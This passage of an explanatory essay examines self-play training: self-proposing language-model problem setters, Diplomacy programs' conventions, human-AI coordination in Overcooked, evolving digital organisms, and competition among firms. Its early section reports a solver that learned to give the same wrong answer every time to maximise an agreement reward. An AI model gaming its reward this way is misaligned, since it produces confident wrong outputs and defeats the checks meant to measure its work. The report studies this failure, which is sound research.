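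They also varied the solver's reward. One version checked each answer against the program's real output. The other rewarded each answer by the fraction of attempts that gave the same answer, without using the real output. If 12 of 16 attempts agreed, each of those 12 received a reward of 0.75.

The researchers repeated the experiment in a tiny artificial language in which every valid program has exactly one output. The table gives the share of answers that were correct after training:

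| Filter | Solver's reward | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Correct answers | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60–0.63 |
| Off | Correct answers | 0.002–0.006 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | 0.002–0.007 | 0.18–0.38 |

Even the reward for agreement worked with the filter on, but no reward prevented the collapse in Python without it. Under the agreement reward, the solver learned to give the same wrong answer every time. All 16 attempts then earned the maximum reward, so nothing in the results could correct the mistake.

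The reward for correct answers failed for a different reason. The proposer filled the training data with programs whose output changed from run to run, so there was no correct answer to learn. This couldn't happen in the artificial language, where the solver with this reward stayed at about its original level.

A few invalid programs did little harm. Accuracy under the agreement reward was still 0.65 when the filter let through 20% of invalid programs, but it was 0.004 when the filter let through 40%. Pu and colleagues tested one small model on two narrow tasks, so the exact thresholds may not carry over to other systems.

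The strict filter also left the solver with few new problems, whereas a chess program can always generate new games. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs were both valid and suitable for the solver. The solver learned quickly for 160 steps, then more slowly from old problems, and stopped improving after about 440.

Training can also stall because the problems become too easy. *PopuLoRA* compares a single model that acts as both teacher and student with a population of four teachers and four students. All eight share one frozen copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and each has its own small set of additional weights. A teacher gets a higher reward the more often the student it faces fails, provided the student solves the problem at least once.

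The single model drifted towards trivial programs, such as one that multiplies a number by three, and solved nearly all of them. The penalty for invalid programs may help explain this. Suppose half of the harder programs the model writes are valid, and each valid one earns 0.5. An invalid program earns −1, so the harder programs earn −0.25 on average, whereas a trivial but valid program earns 0.

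In the population, teachers and students took turns in the lead. The teachers' problems became too hard, the students caught up, and the teachers then found harder ones. Neither side pulled away for good, so the contest avoided disengagement. The average member of the population also did better on outside tests:

| Test | Single model | Population average |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 76.8 | 78.7 |
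| MBPP+ (coding) | 69.3 | 70.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (recent coding contests) | 17.3 | 27.0 |
| Average of seven maths tests | 34.1 | 38.2 |

Each member was trained as much as the single model, so the population had eight times as many training updates in total. But one teacher and one student were enough to beat the single model on most tests, which suggests that separating the roles matters more than the number of models.

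In chess, by contrast, sharing one network keeps the two sides equal, and the program can't make the game easier for both of them. A model that sets its own problems can drift toward easier ones, but it doesn't always do so. Chae and colleagues found that the proposer in a fully trained Absolute Zero model set harder questions as training went on.

### Tasks with no certain answer

For an essay or a piece of advice, there is no program to run. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, use a third model as a judge. The proposer earns more when the solver's answers get low scores, and the solver trains on the tasks where its scores vary most. (That is the equivalent of choosing a high p(1 − p) when an answer can be better or worse instead of right or wrong.)

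A fixed judge eventually can't tell the solver's good answers from its better ones. J-Zero therefore trains the judge too, on pairs of answers where one should be better because of how the system produced it. The judge learns to rate the solver's answer above the proposer's, because only the solver has been trained to answer well. It also learns to rate an answer assembled from solutions to smaller parts of a task above one written in one attempt.

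J-Zero started from Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base. It beat earlier self-training methods by an average of 4.2 points on 11 tests with checkable answers and 8.0 points on three tests without them. It kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the earlier methods got worse after two.

The judge began as an existing model already trained to score answers. "Ought to be better" is also a much weaker guarantee than checkmate. If a long answer assembled from parts is sometimes worse than a short one, the judge will learn to prefer the worse answer, and the solver will learn to write it.

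### New skills, or skills the model already had

Unlike AlphaZero, a language model is trained on a large amount of text before self-play starts, so a higher score may mean only that it makes better use of what it learned from that text.

Chae and colleagues tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 100 attempts and training raises that to 50 in 100. With one attempt each, the trained model looks far better. With 500 attempts each, the base model has a 99% chance of solving it at least once, and the difference almost disappears.

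In one comparison on coding and maths tests, Absolute Zero models of 3 and 7 billion parameters did better than their base models when given few attempts and worse when given many. The difference with many attempts was not statistically significant, so training may not have weakened the models, but there was no sign that it had extended what they could do.

The game experiments support the same conclusion. SPIRAL's games contain no mathematics beyond simple arithmetic, yet scores on maths tests rose, so the mathematical knowledge must have come from pretraining. GameSmith needed about 1,000 game records, very little material for learning a new skill, to raise the average from 45.5 to 62.3, and more records barely helped.

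SPIRAL also tested models on games they hadn't trained on. Playing Pig Dice against Gemini-2.0-Flash, Qwen3-4B-Base won 0.2% of its games before training and 97.6% after training only on noughts and crosses. The instruction-tuned model in the same comparison also won 97.6%, without SPIRAL's training. Noughts and crosses can't have taught the base model much about dice, so the training probably taught it to follow the rules and give its moves in the right form.

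Chae and colleagues go further and argue that self-play can never find a solution to which the base model gives zero probability. That is true, but it rules out little, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability. AlphaZero's first network was no better than chance and still led to superhuman play. However, some random chess games produce a winner, whereas random text almost never solves a maths problem, so in practice a language model can learn only from solutions it already finds now and then.

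AlphaZero's tree search helped with this. SPIRAL, Absolute Zero and SPADE learn from the model's own sampled answers without such a search, whereas AlphaProof searches for proofs. The evidence that self-play only brings out existing skills therefore comes from small models that lack search, one of AlphaZero's main advantages.

### Experience and competition

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue that a model should improve by acting in an environment and learning from the rewards that follow, instead of relying only on what people have written. Zhao and colleagues end their paper with Silver and Sutton's slogan, "welcome to the era of experience".

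In the November 2025 remark quoted earlier, Ilya Sutskever objected that direct competition trains "too narrow" a set of skills. SPIRAL is some evidence against this, since training on negotiation and poker improved scores on maths tests. But if that training brought out skills the model had already learned in pretraining, the gains don't show that competition alone can teach a broad range of skills.

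The two positions are compatible because a model can learn from experience without an opponent, for example by writing a program, running it and seeing it fail. Absolute Zero and SPADE are closer to this than to chess, because the computer checks whether an answer is right and the proposer only chooses the problem.

Leading laboratories' public support for self-play is harder to judge. The J-Zero paper, which has a co-author at Google DeepMind, calls self-improving language models "a promising path toward superintelligence", but this is the view of a research paper, not a company's plan. Liu and colleagues cite reports that major laboratories are considering spending more than $1 billion a year on training environments. People can also build such environments by hand, so these reports don't show that the laboratories use self-play.

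## Competition among many parties: alliances, evolution and markets

The last premise of the argument is that competition would produce the same gains in other fields. Most of those fields differ from chess because the people in them can win or lose together. Two firms can both profit from a deal, and two countries can both suffer from a war. Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2022), in their survey *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, divide problems with several learners into competitive, cooperative and mixed ones. Chess is competitive, while most of economic and political life is mixed.

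### Two conventions that fail when mixed

Two people are walking towards each other in a narrow corridor, and each has to step to their own left or their own right. If both step left or both step right, they pass and score 1 each. Otherwise, they bump into each other and score 0.

| | The other steps left | The other steps right |
|---|---|---|
| **You step left** | 1 each | 0 each |
| **You step right** | 0 each | 1 each |

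When two people walk toward each other, "both step left" is an equilibrium, since neither person gains by changing sides alone, and so is "both step right". But if one person comes from a town where everybody steps left and the other from a town where everybody steps right, they collide, even though each is following a strategy from an equilibrium.

This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent. In the corridor, the only strategy with a guaranteed average score is to pick a side at random. It averages ½ against everyone, half of what either convention gives.

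Two copies of a program learning this game by self-play would start by choosing sides at random, drift towards whichever side did slightly better early on, and end up scoring 1 every time. Another training run might settle on the other side. Each program would have a perfect record against itself, and you couldn't tell from that record that the two programs would collide with each other or with people. Neither further training nor a proof that training reaches an equilibrium would help, because each program has already reached one.

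### Self-play in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy has this problem on a large scale. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and anyone who controls 18 wins. On each turn, all players write orders for their units and reveal them simultaneously. A unit may support another player's unit, and because all units are equally strong, attackers usually need support to make progress. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) notes that the game's design prevents anyone from winning without help. The seven scores always add up to the same total, but two allies can both gain at the expense of a third player.

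Researchers at Facebook trained a program called DORA to play Diplomacy without conversation. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a training loop much like AlphaZero's that uses no human games. Because players move simultaneously, DORA computes an approximate equilibrium for each turn instead of using AlphaZero's tree search. A player often has more than 10^20 possible combinations of orders, so DORA's network proposes a small number of them, and the program also tries local changes to those.

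The team first tested DORA on a popular two-player version, France against Austria, which keeps the full game's map and nearly all its rules. In 26 games against top human players, DORA scored an average of 78% after a correction for luck. Like KataGo, DORA still had weaknesses, and a program trained to beat it won 90.5% of their games.

In the seven-player game, the researchers put one copy of a program among six copies of another. A player as good as the others would score one seventh, or 14.3%. SearchBot, the main comparison, was an earlier program that had learned from human games.

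| Single player | Six other players | Single player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first training run | DORA, second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second training run | DORA, first training run | 3.2% |

The last two rows are the most informative. Both versions of DORA came from the same method and differed only in their random starting points, yet each did badly among copies of the other. A lack of skill can't easily explain that. Bakhtin and colleagues think the runs settled on different conventions. For example, two players who both want to attack a third must also agree on which of them attacks and which supports, because a supporting order has no effect unless it matches the other player's move exactly.

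SearchBot only resembles a human player, but a later tournament tested DORA against real people. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program, and nobody knew which player was the program. DORA scored 13% and came 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. Its method had beaten the best human players in the two-player version, but in this tournament DORA did about as well as an average participant.

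### Keeping self-play close to human conventions

One remedy is to begin self-play with a network that already imitates people. The 2022 study compared this with other ways of using human games. It measured the programs in a varied group of other programs and entered three of those below in the tournament with people:

| Program | How it used human games | Score among programs | Score among people |
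|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Not at all | 13% | 13% |
| DNVI | To start training | 15% | – |
| DNVI-NPU | To start training, and to propose moves in every training game | 20% | – |
| BRBot | To build imitations of people, which it trained to beat | 18% | 23% |
| Diplodocus-High | To penalize moves that people rarely make, throughout training | 28% | 27% |

Starting from human play helped DNVI only a little. Its moves matched people's less and less as training went on, because self-play did not reward keeping a human convention once its copies had adopted another.

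Diplodocus gave it a reason. On each turn, the program looks for the probabilities π that maximize

(expected result under π) − λ × KL(π, τ)

where τ is a policy that imitates people and KL again measures how far π has moved away. The formula is much like the one for AlphaZero's search, with human play in place of the network's first guesses. Here the probability of each move a comes out proportional to

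τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ)

where Q(a) is the expected result of the move. Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, and B's expected score is higher by 0.1. With λ at 0.1, the formula gives B a probability of about 23%. With λ at 0.01, it gives B more than 99.9%. A large λ therefore describes a player who mostly follows custom, and a small one describes a player who mostly follows the calculation. Diplodocus assumes that the other players are a mixture of these types, and plays with a small λ itself.

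Diplodocus-High came first in the tournament, but 50 games each are too few to separate it from BRBot, because both averages have a standard error of four percentage points. DORA's average was much lower, at 13%.

In 2022 the same company, by then renamed Meta, built Cicero, which plays the full game with conversation. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues used records of 125,261 human games, about 40,000 of which included messages. Cicero predicts what the other players will do from the board and the conversation, plans its own orders, and uses a language model to write messages that fit the plan. The researchers trained its planning by self-play, with a penalty for departing too far from human behaviour. In 40 games of an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played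 more than once.

The limits of self-play are especially clear in conversation. Copies of a program could invent their own language and cooperate perfectly, but that language would almost certainly not be English. The researchers point out that even unlimited computing power wouldn't fix this. In Go, human games were mainly a source of good moves, and AlphaGo Zero could find better ones by itself. In Diplomacy, a program also needs human games to learn which conventions people use, because it can't work those out from the rules.

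### Cooperating with people in a kitchen

Diplomacy mixes cooperation with rivalry. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses a game with no rivalry, a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it in a dish. Both earn the same reward for each soup.

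Carroll and colleagues ask why programs trained by self-play do so well against people, whom they never meet during training. They suggest that it is because the games are competitive. When a program expects perfect play from an opponent, the opponent's mistakes can only help it, but when it expects perfect play from a partner, the partner's mistakes can hurt them both. In the paper's zero-sum example, the program chooses a move that is worth 3 against the best reply, and it gets 7 when the person makes a mistake. In the shared-reward example, the program chooses a move that is worth 8 if its partner does the right thing, and both get 1 when the partner makes a mistake.

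To test this, the researchers recorded pairs of people cooking in five kitchens and trained networks to imitate them. They used one imitation as a training partner for a new program and kept another for testing. Other programs trained only with copies of themselves or with a population of similar programs.

The programs trained without human data worked very well with programs trained the same way, but much worse with the imitation of a human player used for testing. In two of the kitchens, a planning program that computed nearly perfect joint plans had the same trouble, because its plans relied on the partner moving as efficiently as it did. The problem therefore probably doesn't lie only in how the programs learned.

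Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each partnered with one type of program. The program trained with an imitation of people scored significantly higher overall than either of the others. It did better in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. The advantage was smaller than in the simulations, perhaps because people learned to work around their partner's habits.

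Some of those habits resembled the corridor game. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-trained programs usually played as if everyone would move in the same direction, either clockwise or anticlockwise. People didn't favour one direction, so person and program kept colliding until the person gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-trained program used only one. It would wait for someone to collect soup from that pot while its human partner filled the other.

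Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation, that any sufficiently varied partner, human or not, would have helped. They thought this unlikely, since the population of programs had done no better than self-play, but they didn't rule it out. Later experiments give it some support. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), a program trained on a range of conventions worked with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. It was the only one of four programs to beat people's average score with an expert human partner, although the evidence was modest (p = 0.045).

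Training a program with varied partners helps it work with people only if the partners' goals include what people want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and cooks only with tomatoes. A program trained with a varied pool of partners added onions to the person's tomatoes, which made a worthless soup. All its training partners had been trying to score well, and onion soup scored better.

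### Digital organisms and their parasites

Leibo and colleagues had natural evolution in mind as well as games when they argued that competition leads to innovation. That idea is hard to test on fossils, because nobody can rerun the history of life without a particular rival. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) ran such an experiment on small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for resources.

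Each program, or host, obtains resources by performing at least one of nine logic functions. The researchers measured a function's complexity by the number of basic operations it needs, from one to five. The most complex function requires a sequence of nearly 20 instructions that work together precisely, yet it brings the host no more resources than the simplest. Parasites are also self-copying programs. A parasite can infect a host if both perform at least one of the same functions, and it then takes 80% of the host's computing time.

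All hosts started with one of the two simplest functions. After the same length of time, the hardest function had evolved in 17 of 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without. Zaman and colleagues then changed what the hosts faced:

| What the hosts faced | Average complexity of the hosts |
|---|---|
| Parasites that evolved along with them | Highest |
| The same, but with all parasites removed halfway through | Well below the highest, but above hosts that never had parasites |
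| A fixed mixture of parasites from the middle of an earlier run | In between |
| Parasites that changed as they had in an earlier run, whatever these hosts did | In between |
| One parasite at a time, replaced each time a host resisted it | About the same as with no parasites |
| No parasites | Lowest |

The results with fixed parasites show that a difficult environment wasn't enough to produce the full effect. Hosts became most complex when the parasites could respond to them, which is the main idea of an autocurriculum. The results with recorded parasites also support this, but less clearly, because those parasites died out in 30 of the runs, compared with 12 of the original runs, leaving many hosts without parasites for part of the experiment.

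Zaman and colleagues think that hosts evolved complex functions because of the parasites' "memory". The typical parasite came to perform four or five functions, including ones that most hosts had abandoned, so a host could escape only by finding a function that was new to the parasites. They reject an arms race in which more complex hosts resist simpler parasites as a sufficient explanation, because a complex function gives no protection against a parasite that can perform it, and without the parasites' memory hosts could have switched back and forth between two simple functions forever.

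A single parasite can't preserve as much of that history, which would explain why facing one at a time had no effect. AlphaStar's league solved the same problem by keeping past players as opponents. (The one-at-a-time test lasted only 50 rounds, so it may also have given the hosts less opportunity to change.)

These experiments are better evidence that rivals can create new challenges than that rivalry is the best way to produce complexity. In an earlier study with the same software, organisms evolved without parasites but received larger rewards for harder functions, and the hardest evolved in 23 of 50 populations. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but planned rewards did at least as well as parasites at producing complexity.

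Complexity also isn't the same as improvement. A host with the hardest function gets no more resources than one with a simpler function, and may copy itself more slowly. When the experiment started with hosts that could perform only the hardest function, parasites at first made the hosts simpler, because switching to a simpler function was the easiest way to escape the parasites. Complexity then levelled off at a higher level than in populations without parasites.

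### Competition between firms

Economists have disagreed for decades about whether competition makes firms more innovative. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) traces the two sides to Joseph Schumpeter and Kenneth Arrow. Schumpeter argued in 1943 that competition discourages innovation by taking away its reward. If rivals can copy a new product at once, its inventor earns nothing to cover the cost of developing it.

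Arrow showed in 1962 that a monopolist may gain less from an invention than a firm facing competition. Suppose the invention brings its owner a profit of 15. A monopolist that already earns 10 gains only 5 from it, whereas a firm that earns no profit because of competition gains the full 15.

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, combined the two arguments in a model of industries with two firms. The firms are either level in technology or one step apart. If they are a step apart, the leader earns a fixed profit and the laggard earns nothing. If they are level, their profit depends on how hard they compete. The table shows the immediate gains from innovating if a leader earns 100:

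| Competition between level firms | Profit of each level firm | Gain from pulling ahead | Gain from catching up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (they collude fully) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Strong | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| As strong as possible | 0 | 100 | 0 |

More competition therefore encourages level firms to innovate and discourages laggards. (A laggard still has some reason to catch up even in the last row, because it might later pull ahead.)

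The effect on the whole economy depends on how many industries are level. When there is little competition, level firms have little reason to break away, so most industries stay level and more competition increases innovation. When there is a lot, firms break away quickly and laggards are slow to catch up, so most industries are uneven and more competition reduces innovation. Innovation can therefore follow an *inverted U*, first rising with competition and then falling. Under other assumptions about profits and how easily laggards copy, the model gives a steady rise or a steady fall.

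An evenly matched market encourages firms to innovate by making it more profitable to get ahead, but they must already know how to innovate. In self-play, by contrast, an evenly matched game helps a program learn more about its play from the result.

Aghion and colleagues tested the model on 311 British firms in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how low profits were relative to sales. The data fitted an inverted U, in which innovation rose with competition up to about the typical level and then fell. Because successful innovation can itself change profits, they also used changes in competition that came from government policy, such as privatizations and the European single market, and found the same shape. The curve was steeper in industries where firms were technologically close, as the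 model predicts.

They also found that firms in more competitive industries were further apart in technology. Competition between firms can therefore reduce the technological closeness that makes it useful, whereas AlphaZero's two sides are always evenly matched.

### Later tests of the inverted U

The pattern has not held up well in other data. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited*, found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation among listed American manufacturers. Hashmi suggests that the American and British results differ because British firms were closer to each other in technology, and found some evidence for this, but differences in the data and samples might also explain the gap.

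*Competition and Innovation: An inverted-U relationship using Japanese industry data* studied Japanese firms from 1964 to 2006 and found an inverted U with a simple model. The pattern became fragile when the researchers let the relationship vary between decades and industries. In FORRT's replication database, the entry *Competition and Innovation* lists a 2011 paper by Correa that found the original result does not hold.

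The statistician Andrew Gelman returned to the original British data after two of the researchers behind the study had won the Nobel prize in economics. In his blog post *Questions about statistical claims in paper from recent Nobel prize winners* (2025), he argued that the raw points look like a curve that rises and flattens out without falling. The original analysis had fitted a quadratic, which can't flatten out without turning down again.

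Gelman (2025) then tried a more flexible curve. *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"* reports a probability of over 99% that innovation rises and then falls as competition increases, which supports the inverted U despite his own objection. But that result depends on his model's assumption that the curve has the same shape in every industry. He was also still concerned about whether patents and profit margins measure innovation and competition.

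Together, these studies give some support to the idea that the effect of competition on innovation depends on how close the rivals are. They don't support a general rule that more competition produces more innovation, or that there is one best amount of competition.

### Rivalry without free games or a final score

Losing a training game used computing time but did AlphaZero no other harm. A firm that loses to a competitor may close, and an infected host loses most of its computing time. The survivors may be better than those that failed even if none of them learned anything. Griffith and Van Reenen describe how competition can raise a country's productivity simply by shrinking inefficient firms and letting productive ones grow.

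A firm also can't replay last year with a different product to find out whether its decision was a mistake, whereas AlphaZero could reach similar positions many times and try other moves.

Unlike chess, market competition also has no agreed way to score the result. Griffith and Van Reenen find serious problems with each of the usual measures of innovation. A patent may cover a technology worth billions or a trivial improvement. Research spending measures effort instead of results, and productivity figures may reflect better management or higher prices.

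The largest difference is that one person's innovation can benefit others. A firm's discovery may take customers from its rivals, but it may also teach them something they can use. According to Griffith and Van Reenen, most studies find that the second effect is larger, so firms do less research than would be best for society. Governments try to correct this partly by limiting competition. A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly, and in return the inventor must publish the idea so that others can build on it.
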